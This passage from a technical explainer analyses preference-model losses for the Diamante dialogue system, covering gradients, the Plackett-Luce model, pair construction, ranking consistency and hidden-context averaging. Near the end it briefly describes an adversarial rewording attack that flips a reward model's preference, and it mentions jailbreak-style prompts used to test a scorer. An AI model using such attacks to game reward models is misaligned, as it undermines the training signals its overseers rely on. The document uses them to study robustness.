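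If the scores moved directly by the size of their gradients, they would become 2.142, 1.399 and −1.041. The gap between human and model responses would grow from 0.5 to 0.74, while the gap between model and random responses would shrink from 2.5 to 2.44. One term of the loss acts to widen that second gap, but the human-over-model term lowers the model response's score by more than the random response's score falls.

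The table adds three other cases. In the last two, one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order.

| Situation | Scores (human, model, random) | Loss | Human gradient | Model gradient | Random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.693 | −0.333 | 0 | +0.333 |
| Model close to human | 2, 1.5, −1 | 0.201 | −0.142 | +0.101 | +0.041 |
| Model halfway | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.150 | −0.077 | 0 | +0.077 |
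| Model above human | 1.5, 2, −1 | 0.367 | −0.233 | +0.192 | +0.041 |
| Model below random | 2, −1, −0.5 | 0.367 | −0.041 | −0.192 | +0.233 |

The gradients for the scores of the human and random responses are never exactly zero, so the loss keeps pushing these two scores apart even when their order is right, and the scale of the scores can keep growing.

### What the human-over-random term adds

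If the human response scores above the model response, and the model response scores above the random one, then the human response also scores above the random one. The human-over-random term therefore adds no constraint on the order beyond those set by the other two terms.

The term comparing the human and random responses adds to the push on both of their scores. When all three scores are equal, it supplies half of the upward push on the human score and half of the downward push on the random score. At scores of 2 (human), 1.5 (model) and −1 (random), it still supplies 38% of the push on the random score, but only 11% of the push on the human score. It has no direct effect on the model score because it doesn't include that score.

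The term matters most early in training, when it helps separate the scores of the highest- and lowest-ranked responses. When the scores are in the right order, its margin is the sum of the other two margins, so its error is the smallest of the three and its contribution shrinks first.

### Why the loss favours a model response halfway between

The model gradient is zero in the first and third rows of the table, where $s_M$ lies exactly midway between the other two scores.

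To see why, fix the gap between the human and random responses at $g = s_H - s_R$ and let $x = s_H - s_M$. The human-over-random term is now a constant, and the part of the loss that depends on the model response is

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big[\log(1 + e^{-x}) + \log(1 + e^{-(g - x)})\Big].$$

Its derivative is zero when the two remaining errors are equal, which requires $x = g - x$, or $x = g/2$. The expression is convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so this is its only minimum. With the human response at 2 and the random response at −1, moving the model response from 1.5 down to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.201 to 0.150.

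The midpoint comes from giving the two terms equal weight. It doesn't reflect people's preferences, because no annotator said how much better the joke was than the dull remark, or the dull remark than the complaint about trains. If the human-over-model term counted twice as much and the gap between the human and random scores were 4, the loss would be lowest with the model score 2.39 below the human score and 1.61 above the random one.

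A trained scorer may not reach the midpoint in every context, because it has to score tens of thousands of contexts with the same parameters and may be unable to tell some model responses from human ones. Even when a model response scores halfway between the human and random responses, its score doesn't show that people consider it half as good as the human response.

### A single likelihood for the whole order

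The three-term loss treats $r_H > r_M > r_R$ as three separate comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model, named after Robin Plackett and Duncan Luce, treats it as one event. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, describe it as a series of choices from the top: someone picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses,

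$$P(r_H > r_M > r_R) = \frac{e^{s_H}}{e^{s_H} + e^{s_M} + e^{s_R}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_M}}{e^{s_M} + e^{s_R}}.$$

With only two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation from noisy judgement also applies, except that the annotator now sorts all the responses by perceived quality instead of picking the better of two.

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Let $p_H$, $p_M$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities of choosing each response from all three, and let $q_M$ and $q_R$ be the probabilities of choosing each from the last two. The gradients are

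$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PL}}{\partial s_H} = p_H - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PL}}{\partial s_M} = p_M + q_M - 1 = p_M - q_R, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{PL}}{\partial s_R} = p_R + q_R.$$

When the scores are equal, each $p$ is 1/3 and each $q$ is 1/2, so the gradients for the human, model and random responses are −2/3, −1/6 and +5/6. Gradient descent now raises the model response's score from the start.

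The difference comes from how the model response loses to the human one. In the three-term loss, it loses to the human response in a two-way comparison at even odds, which pushes its score down with a strength of 1/2. It also beats the random response at even odds, which pushes its score up by the same amount, so the two cancel. Plackett-Luce compares the human response with both others at once, and they share the downward push, so the model response receives only 1/3 of it. Beating the random response still pushes its score up by 1/2, so the net gradient is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

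The two losses also differ in which outcomes they allow. Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes. Six are orders and two are cycles, such as human over model, model over random and random over human. At equal scores, the three-term loss implicitly gives each outcome a probability of 1/8. In the Plackett-Luce model, a single perceived quality for each response determines all three comparisons, so cycles are impossible and each order has a probability of 1/6 at equal scores.

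These differences shrink as the scores separate:

| Scores (human, model, random) | Loss | Human gradient | Model gradient | Random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Three-term | −0.333 | 0 | +0.333 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Plackett-Luce | −0.667 | −0.167 | +0.833 |
| 2, 1.5, −1 | Three-term | −0.142 | +0.101 | +0.041 |
| 2, 1.5, −1 | Plackett-Luce | −0.396 | +0.290 | +0.106 |

The Plackett-Luce gradients are larger partly because that loss is a sum of two terms, while the three-term loss is a mean. At the second set of scores, the two sets of gradients have nearly the same proportions. The model response's preferred position is nearly the same too. For a fixed gap $g$, setting the Plackett-Luce gradient to zero gives

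$$s_M - s_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(e^{g} + 1),$$

which is always a little above halfway. For a gap of 3 it is 1.52 instead of 1.5.

Replacing Diamante's preference loss with Plackett-Luce would therefore change the early updates more than the later ones. The larger gradients would also give the preference loss more influence relative to the language-modelling loss, unless the preference weight were reduced.

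### What splitting a ranking into pairs costs

Developers either train on whole rankings with Plackett-Luce or break rankings into pairs for a Bradley-Terry loss. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both approaches, and Lambert gives the early chatbots Starling 7B and 34B as examples of the first.

The pairs are not independent, because if an annotator overrates one response, every pair that contains it is affected. Splitting can still recover the right answer. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) proved that when rankings are drawn at random from a Plackett-Luce model, an estimator built from all the pairs in each ranking approaches the true worths as the number of rankings grows.

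Using the pairwise logistic loss on all pairs loses some precision compared with the Plackett-Luce likelihood. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods, assuming that the score is a linear function of fixed features, as if only the scalar head were trained. Both methods converge to the true parameters, but with many rankings the Plackett-Luce estimates vary less. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, Plackett-Luce had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

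Splitting a ranking of three responses into pairs probably loses little precision. When all three are equally good, the variance formulas give 12/7 for Plackett-Luce and 16/9 for the pairs, in the same units. Splitting would then need about 4% more rankings to reach the same precision.

An experiment with robots found no clear difference in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close it was to finishing its task. They trained one preference model on the whole rankings and another on all the pairs, then used each to train the robot. With three images per ranking, the robots' average success rates were:

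| Task | Plackett-Luce | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 74% | 83% |
| Closing a door | 40% | 44% |
| Pressing a button | 22% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Rankings of four and five images also showed no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The result closest to significance was for pressing a button with five images, where Plackett-Luce reached 26% and all pairs reached 7%. Each average comes from only five training runs, which often varied from near 0% to near 100%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Katkuri and colleagues also report that Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) got better results from splitting rankings than from the full likelihood, with less computation.

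The choice of pairs matters more. Under Khetan and Oh's rule for pairs taken from Plackett-Luce rankings, a loss that compares the response in one position with any lower response must compare it with every lower response and weight those pairs equally. The three-term loss satisfies this rule. Without the human-over-random term, it would break the rule by comparing the top response with the middle one but not with the bottom one. That term is therefore needed to estimate the score gaps correctly, even though it seems redundant for ordering the responses.

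An example shows what goes wrong. Let responses A, B and C have worths of 4, 2 and 1, and take 105 rankings in the proportions that Plackett-Luce predicts:

| Ranking | Number |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 |
| B, A, C | 24 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 |

A is above C in 84 rankings and below it in 21, which is the correct ratio of 4 to 1. Counting only neighbouring pairs excludes the rankings with B in the middle. This removes 40 of A's wins and only 5 of C's, leaving 44 to 16, or 2.75 to 1. The stronger response loses more of its wins because a third response is more likely to fall between the two when the stronger one is above the weaker. A would still rank first here, but the estimated gap would be too small. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that using only neighbouring pairs gives the wrong worths unless all the true worths are equal.

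They also compared using all pairs with using only neighbouring pairs on simulated data and on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. On the simulated rankings, using all pairs was about as accurate as the standard algorithm for maximising the Plackett-Luce likelihood, and using only neighbouring pairs was less accurate. On the sushi data, the estimates from neighbouring pairs did not converge to the values that the standard algorithm found with all 5,000 rankings.

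These theorems apply only partly to Diamante. They assume that annotators rank the same kinds of items and sometimes disagree, so that how often each order occurs gives information about the items' worth. Diamante instead fixes the order by where each response came from. The theorems support splitting a real ranking into three equally weighted pairs, but they cannot show that Diamante's assumed ranking is correct.

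### Neighbours, extremes or all pairs: a test on role-play

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, compared ways of building pairs from real dialogue rankings. They were training preference models for role-play, in which a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. Annotators ranked five responses to each context, and the researchers turned the rankings into training pairs in three ways:

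| Pairs used | Pairs in a ranking of five | Total training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 4 | about 140,000 |
| Any pair with the best or worst response | 7 | about 220,000 |
| All | 10 | about 290,000 |

All three models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the Bradley-Terry loss with the same settings. The model trained on neighbouring responses did not converge reliably and often gave contradictory orders for responses far apart in the ranking. The other two models did better. The accuracy of the model trained on all pairs rose steadily for two epochs and declined slightly in the third, while the accuracy of the model trained on the best and worst responses rose early and then fluctuated.

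Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to weak gradients from closely matched responses. That explanation is doubtful because a small margin produces a large error and therefore a large score gradient, although the gradients from two similar texts can partly cancel inside the network. Noisy labels may be the bigger problem. Annotators find neighbouring responses the hardest to order, and Ding and colleagues note that even experienced annotators struggled to rank all five. When the researchers used majority votes to remove uncertain examples, both of the better schemes became more stable.

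The experiment does not isolate the effect of which pairs are chosen, because the all-pairs scheme also had twice as many pairs as the neighbours scheme. The best/worst scheme trained reasonably well even though it also breaks Khetan and Oh's rule by comparing the second response with the fifth but not with the third or fourth. In practice, a moderate bias in the gaps may matter less than having some pairs with a clear winner.

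The final RoleRM model chose the better response in 88.3% of test pairs, compared with 70.6% for the best existing preference model. This difference doesn't measure the benefit of any pairing scheme, because the final model also had cleaner labels and a lot of additional data.

For Diamante's three responses, the best/worst scheme is the same as using all pairs, so the only real alternative is to compare only neighbours. The failure in role-play might not recur with Diamante, because a model response and a random one, though neighbours in its order, are usually much easier to tell apart than the third and fourth best of five responses written for the same context.

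### Keeping pairs that share a response together

When OpenAI trained the preference model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shuffling the pairs from every ranking into one dataset made the model overfit after a single pass through the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the comparisons from one prompt are highly correlated. With $K$ ranked responses, each response appears in $K - 1$ pairs, so shuffling can put it in $K - 1$ separate updates per pass, and the network can memorise it over those updates. OpenAI solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in one batch.

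Each response in a quadruple appears in two pairs. Diamante's loss is defined on the whole quadruple, so it keeps these pairs in the same update. If a developer split the roughly 78,000 contexts into 234,000 shuffled pairs, each response would take part in two updates per epoch instead of one. Over five epochs, a human response would take part in ten updates, even if the developer redrew the other two responses.

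Grouping also halves the computation, because the network scores each of the three responses once and uses each score in two terms, whereas three separate pairs would require six scores. Grouping also lets the opposing gradients on the model response's score cancel before the parameters change. With shuffled pairs, one update would lower that score and a different one would raise it.

### One training step

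The pseudocode below computes the three-term loss for one batch. It uses $\text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, and $\text{softplus}(s_M - s_H)$ equals $-\log \sigma(s_H - s_M)$. Computing the sigmoid and then taking its logarithm can fail when a margin is very negative, because the sigmoid rounds to zero. Standard libraries provide a softplus function that avoids this.

```
total = 0

for each context c in the batch, with human response r_H:
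    r_M = a random choice from the seven candidates
          (choose again if it is identical to r_H)
    r_R = a random response from elsewhere in the dataset

    s_H, log_prob = score r_H and compute log p(r_H | c)
    s_M = score r_M in context c
    s_R = score r_R in context c

    preference_loss = ( softplus(s_M - s_H)
                      + softplus(s_R - s_H)
                      + softplus(s_R - s_M) ) / 3

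    total = total + preference_loss - log_prob

loss = total / number of contexts in the batch
compute the gradient of loss for every parameter
update the parameters with Adam
```

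## What the score converges to, and whether it ranks correctly

Gradients show which way training moves the scores, but not their final values. To find those, suppose the training data are unlimited and the network can represent any scoring function. The scores that minimize the loss then depend only on how often each source produces each response.

### With human and model responses only

Take one context and leave out the random responses for now. Let $p_H(r)$ be the probability that an annotator settles on response $r$ in this context, and $p_M(r)$ the probability that the model generates it. If the two draws are independent, the expected loss is

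$$-\sum_{x}\sum_{y} p_H(x)\,p_M(y)\,\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(y)\big).$$

Two particular responses $x$ and $y$ can meet in two ways: $x$ is the human response and $y$ the model response, or the reverse. Writing $d = s(x) - s(y)$, these two cases contribute

$$-p_H(x)\,p_M(y)\log\sigma(d) \;-\; p_H(y)\,p_M(x)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d)$ equals the ratio of the two weights. Since $\sigma(d)/\sigma(-d) = e^d$, the best margin is

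$$d = \log\frac{p_H(x)}{p_M(x)} - \log\frac{p_H(y)}{p_M(y)}.$$

This is a number that depends only on $x$, minus the same kind of number for $y$. A single scoring function can therefore give every pair its best margin at once:

$$s^*(c, r) = \log\frac{p_H(r \mid c)}{p_M(r \mid c)} + k(c),$$

where $k(c)$ is any constant for each context. The loss for each pair has only one minimum, so no other scores do as well. Uematsu and Lee (2017) proved this result for items from any two categories in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*.

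The score thus measures how much more likely a response is to come from the human source than from the model. Suppose annotators write the joke about saving the fur 2% of the time and the model produces it 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 20 and the score is 3.0. If annotators write the dull remark 1% of the time and the model produces it 10% of the time, its score is −2.3. A sensible question about the cat's age that both sources produce 5% of the time scores 0, well below the joke, because the model produces it as often as people do.

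In Diamante the two draws are not fully independent, because annotators see the candidates before they respond. This dependence helps when they select a candidate unchanged. Suppose they choose among the seven candidates in proportion to worth, as in the Plackett-Luce model. From a set that contains $x$ and $y$ and has total worth $T$, they choose $x$ with probability $\pi_x/T$ and $y$ with probability $\pi_y/T$. Diamante then draws the other one as $r_M$ with the same probability in both cases. The two orders therefore occur in the ratio $\pi_x$ to $\pi_y$, and the best margin is $\log \pi_x - \log \pi_y$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

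A scorer trained on selected responses learns what people prefer. When annotators write the responses from scratch, the log-ratio better describes the score, and it rewards anything that distinguishes human text from model text, whether or not it makes the response better.

### Adding the random source

Let $p_R(r)$ be the probability of drawing $r$ at random from the dataset. The three-term loss weights its three pairs equally, so the total weight of the cases in which $x$ ranks above $y$ is

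$$W(x, y) = p_H(x)\,p_M(y) + p_H(x)\,p_R(y) + p_M(x)\,p_R(y),$$

and when the two responses meet, the probability that $x$ ranks above $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ above } y) = \frac{W(x,y)}{W(x,y) + W(y,x)}.$$

To see which response usually ranks higher, subtract the two weights. The difference factorises if one adds and subtracts $p_M(x)\,p_M(y)$:

$$W(x,y) - W(y,x) = \big(p_H(x)+p_M(x)\big)\big(p_M(y)+p_R(y)\big) - \big(p_H(y)+p_M(y)\big)\big(p_M(x)+p_R(x)\big).$$

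This is positive exactly when $\rho(x) > \rho(y)$, where

$$\rho(r) = \frac{p_H(r)+p_M(r)}{p_M(r)+p_R(r)}.$$

The numerator contains the two sources that can supply the better response in a pair, and the denominator contains the two that can supply the worse one. Because $\rho$ gives each response a single number, the majority order cannot contain a cycle, whatever the three probabilities are.

*A Statistical View of Ranking* (Lee, 2016) presents a theorem from joint work with Uematsu showing that, when items come from three ordered categories and every kind of misordering counts equally, ranking by this ratio minimises the expected number of misordered pairs. The majority order is therefore the right target for the three-term loss if one accepts the assumed order of the sources. The theorem does not establish whether minimising the loss produces that order.

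### An example with three responses

Suppose a context has only three possible responses, A, B and C. A is typical of the human source, B of the model and C of the random draw:

| Response | Human | Model | Random | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1/3 |

For A against B, the weights are

$$W(A,B) = 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.60, \qquad W(B,A) = 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.12,$$

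so A ranks above B at odds of 5 to 1. By symmetry, the odds of B over C are also 5 to 1. For A against C the weights are 0.77 and 0.05, or 15.4 to 1.

The Bradley-Terry model requires the odds of A over C to be the product of the other two, which is 25. No set of scores can reproduce all three odds, so even with unlimited data the scorer has to compromise. If neighbouring scores differ by $d$, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

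$$0.72\,\sigma(d) + 0.82\,\sigma(2d) = 1.37,$$

and the solution is $d \approx 1.50$. The fitted odds are about 4.5 for each neighbouring pair and 20 for A over C. The scores understate the first two and overstate the third, but the order is right.

If the loss compared only human and model responses, C would score above B, because its ratio of human to model probability is 0.5 and B's is 0.33. C is mostly a random response, but that comparison leaves out the random source, so it would not lower C's score. Comparing only model and random responses would put B above A, because B's ratio of model to random probability is 3 and A's is 2. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015), a paper on learning from pairs and larger groups, reviews a stricter definition of the best ranking of several categories, which requires a single order to be best for every pair of categories. No order of A,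 B and C meets that definition. Minimizing the three-term loss gives an order that is best on average over the three comparisons.

### A case where the loss gets the order wrong

The A, B and C example doesn't prove that the three-term loss always keeps the majority order, and in fact it does not. Consider three other responses:

| Response | Human | Model | Random | $\rho$ | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
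| X | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 1.67 |
| Y | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0 |

X ranks above Y 55% of the time (a weight of 0.18 against 0.15), but the scores that minimise the expected loss rank Y above X and give Y a 56% chance of winning.

The comparisons with Z cause this. X beats Z by 0.63 to 0.16, about 4 to 1, and Y beats Z by 0.81 to 0.08, about 10 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response that beats Z by more must be better, and this indirect evidence for Y outweighs the narrow direct result. More data would not help, because these are already the best scores for unlimited data.

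In this example the direct result is close to even, so the mistake matters little. Diamante's scorer also has little direct evidence about any two particular responses, so nearly all its margins come from indirect evidence anyway.

### Ranking consistency

A loss has ranking consistency if minimising it on ever more data yields the correct order. The log-ratio result shows that the pairwise logistic loss has this property for two sources. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved consistency with the AUC for a broader family, the pairwise losses that are convex, differentiable and non-increasing in the margin, with a negative slope at zero. The AUC is the probability that a random item from the better category scores above a random item from the worse one, with ties counting half.

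The hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - d)$, fails the test because it has a corner at $d = 1$. If one item in a pair is more likely to belong to the better category, the best margin for that pair alone is exactly 1. Three items in order would then need a margin of 1 between neighbours and also between the first and last, which is impossible because the two neighbouring margins sum to 2. Uematsu and Lee showed that minimizing the hinge loss can then give different items the same score. The logistic loss avoids this because its best margins for two sources add up.

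The guarantee disappears once the labels come from something more complicated than two categories. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) studied data in which each example can contain any set of preferences that has no cycle. They proved that the usual convex pairwise losses can give the wrong order even under a strong "low-noise" condition. If D usually beats E and E usually beats F, this condition requires D's advantage over F to be at least as large as the other two advantages combined.

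The following counts satisfy the conditions of their proof:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| D and E | 20 | 0 |
| D and F | 50 | 25 |
| E and F | 5 | 0 |

The majority order is D, E, F, but the logistic loss scores D at 0.90, F at 0 and E at −0.70. E won all five of its comparisons with F but lost all 20 with D, while F won a third of its comparisons with D. There were so few comparisons between E and F that they have little effect on the scores.

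Gao and Zhou's result does not contradict this one, because in their setting the labels belong to single items, and the probabilities for different pairs must be consistent with each other. In Diamante, an intermediate case, the labels also come from single responses, so the majority order has no cycles, but with three sources the probabilities no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Duchi and colleagues also proved that finding the order with the fewest weighted mistakes is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With three sources, sorting by $\rho$ gives that order directly. The only difficulty is that minimizing the three-term loss does not quite produce $\rho$.

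Duchi and colleagues proposed a loss that is linear in the margins, with a penalty on large scores. It ranks items by wins minus losses, so it would make the same mistake on X, Y and Z, because Y's net weight of wins is 0.70 and X's is 0.50. *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) proves that combining many people's preferences about the same items before computing the loss can restore consistency. That requires repeated judgements of the same responses, which dialogue datasets seldom contain.

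A third method does suit three sources. Lee shows that the proportional odds model, a standard way of predicting ordered categories, always ranks by $\rho$ when its own loss is at its minimum. The model places two cut-points, $\theta_1 < \theta_2$, on the score scale. Random responses tend to fall below the lower one, human responses above the upper one and model responses between them. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives

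$$\frac{p_H(r)+p_M(r)}{p_M(r)+p_R(r)} = \frac{\sigma(s - \theta_1)}{\sigma(\theta_2 - s)}.$$

The right-hand side always rises with $s$, so a higher $\rho$ means a higher score. For X, Y and Z, this model would rank X first. The scores in a context can no longer all be shifted by a constant, because the cut-points are the same in every context.

### From unlimited data to a trained network

Real training data are limited. If every possible response had its own separate score, scoring $N$ of them from random comparisons would take at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, as Sun and colleagues point out, but dialogue datasets often have about $N/2$. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), guarantees for estimated worths also depend critically on which items are compared, and the existing conditions for these guarantees can be restrictive when some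 items appear much more often than others. In Diamante, responses to different contexts are never compared.

Sun and colleagues proved that a network that computes scores from fixed numerical representations of the text can recover the true margins as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that preferences vary smoothly with those representations.

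They also argue that recovering the margins is more than most uses require. Let $s$ be the true quality and $\hat{s}$ the learned score. Their order-consistency condition is that for any two distinct pairs of context and response,

$$\big(\hat{s}(c_1, r_1) - \hat{s}(c_2, r_2)\big)\big(s(c_1, r_1) - s(c_2, r_2)\big) > 0.$$

The learned score must be a strictly increasing function of the true score. This is enough to pick the best response, and it allows other training methods, including classifiers. The three-term loss cannot guarantee this relationship across contexts, because each context has its own free constant, but reranking needs it only within a context.

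Nobody observes true quality, so training can only aim for agreement with annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that close agreement with annotators implies agreement with the true order, but the guarantee is weak at realistic error rates. If a scorer agrees with 99.5% of annotations and annotators are at least 97.3% accurate on every pair, the theorem, with one choice of its constants, guarantees only that the scorer orders at least 70% of pairs correctly. The scorers of Yang, Ding and colleagues agreed with 66% to 73% of test comparisons from their own source, far below the level at which the guarantee starts to apply.

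Sun and colleagues conclude that the responses being compared should be fairly close in quality, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the margin. If the true probability is 0.5 and the network estimates 0.505, the margin is off by 0.02. The same error at a true probability of 0.99 puts the margin off by 0.70, or 35 times as much.

Another of their theorems gives the opposite result for ordering, since people make fewer mistakes when responses differ more. In one calculation, increasing the variance of quality tenfold raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 67% to 84%. Comparisons with random responses therefore give reliable orders but imprecise margins. Human and model responses are usually closer in quality, so comparing them can give more precise margins, but more of the labels will be wrong.

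### Cyclic preferences

People's preferences may not form an order at all. This problem is separate from whether the scores match the order in the training data.

Suppose people judge responses by humour, usefulness and brevity, and prefer whichever response is better on two of the three:

| Response | Humour | Usefulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | best | middle | worst |
| Second | worst | best | middle |
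| Third | middle | worst | best |

The second response beats the first on usefulness and brevity, the third beats the second on humour and brevity, and the first beats the third on humour and usefulness. No single score per response can represent this cycle, whatever the loss or amount of data.

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) builds a statistical model on the same idea. Each item has several attributes. Two items are compared on each attribute, with some random noise, and the item that wins on the most attributes is preferred. With one attribute and logistic noise, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Three attributes are enough to reproduce any set of preference probabilities among three items. This model and the flexible scorer in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* can represent a cycle, but a chatbot would need an extra rule to choose which response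 to return, because every response in a cycle loses to another one.

Diamante's data would mostly hide cycles in people's preferences. If the draws from the three sources are independent, $\rho$ always puts the responses in order, even when those preferences are cyclic. A good fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that preferences in conversation form an order.

### Averaging over people who disagree

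Each person may rank responses consistently but in a different order from other people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the scorer's input "hidden context". The annotator's identity is the simplest example. They proved that when hidden context is present, a Bradley-Terry scorer ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat the others on average.

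Borda count can put a minority's favourite first. Suppose 60% of people rank the joke about the fur first, advice to see a vet second and the dull remark third. The other 40% rank the advice first, the dull remark second and the joke third.

| Response | Beats the joke | Beats the vet advice | Beats the dull remark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Vet advice | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
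| Dull remark | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The vet advice gets the highest score, although most people prefer the joke to both of the others. Without the dull remark, the joke would beat the vet advice by 60% to 40%. As with Z in the earlier example, a weak third response changes the order of the two above it. Here that might be an improvement, because nobody puts the vet advice last. But the order depends on which other responses happen to be in the data.

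Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the students come from high-income families and slightly prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The scorer learns to rank that information low, although the few students who need it would lose a great deal without it. If people could report the value of each response on a common scale, fitting a model to those reports with squared error would recover the average value.

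The Borda theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. In quadruples, the sources determine which pairs are compared, so the theorem describes Diamante only roughly. The log-ratio shows more directly how Diamante mixes its 147 annotators. With human and model responses only, $p_H$ is an average over annotators, weighted by how many turns each one contributed. If only a tenth of them ever make a certain kind of joke, its best score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ lower than if all of them made it as often as that tenth do. The score is lower even if the other annotators would have enjoyed the joke, because they were not asked to judge it.

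Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Their method detected the conflict between the two criteria without being told which one each comparison used. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, penalising responses with uncertain scores made the scorer much less likely to prefer harmful responses.

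### Rewording a response can change its rank

A trained scorer can also rank the same two responses differently after someone rewords them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the test pairs of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Ten leading preference models were tested, and all types and sizes lost accuracy. On mathematical problems, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% when the right and wrong responses swapped the formats of their final results.

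They also trained two models, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The penalty is $\alpha\,(s(c, r) - s(c, \tilde{r}))^2$, where $\tilde{r}$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha = 10$. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the changes, and the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing alone in percentage points.

| Test set | Training | Original | Altered | Loss from paraphrasing |
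|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 |
| Difficult chat | With penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 |

For ordinary conversation, the 5-point loss from paraphrasing is the most relevant figure, since few users add rows of quotation marks. Even that may be slightly too high, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. The penalty made the model more stable overall but lowered its accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. It still seems worthwhile for reranking. When each model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied training data for a chatbot, the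 version with the penalty led to better responses, which an AI judge preferred in up to 59% of comparisons.

Wu and colleagues trained their models on ratings, so their results may not carry over exactly to models trained on pairs, but later tests suggest that the problem remains. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a targeted attack that finds the words with the most influence on the margin and has GPT-4o rewrite them without changing the meaning. The attack repeats these steps until the scorer's preference flips, up to a limit of 15 times. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether preference models can match responses to requests for different styles, with three wordings of each request. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% and the Llama-based version 68.0%, but these figures reflect both sensitivity to wording and difficulty in judging style.

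The same weakness appears outside dialogue. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models that score robots' behaviour from images can score the same behaviour differently when someone rephrases the goal, and that larger models and explicit reasoning do not fix this. When the models were used to pick the best of several attempts, the more stable ones picked attempts that had made more real progress.

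When a scorer is trained on human and model responses, its target is somewhat sensitive to wording, because the log-ratio depends on the exact text. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a human response but uses phrases that the model favours, $p_M$ rises, $p_H$ probably falls and the optimal score goes down. More data would make the scorer better at detecting this difference. A penalty like Wu and colleagues' would therefore move Diamante's scorer away from the log-ratio, and probably closer to what people care about.

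## What random responses and model responses each teach the scorer

The log-ratio also shows what a scorer can learn from each kind of comparison. Annotators usually wrote the random response for some other conversation, so its probability doesn't depend on the current context. If the loss compares only human and random responses, the best score is

$$s^*(c, r) = \log\frac{p_H(r \mid c)}{p_R(r)} + k(c).$$

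This is the pointwise mutual information between context and response. It measures how much more likely people are to write $r$ in this context than elsewhere, which is a reasonable definition of relevance. Model responses, unlike random ones, are written for the current context, so comparing them with human responses mostly cancels out relevance and leaves the other differences between human and model writing.

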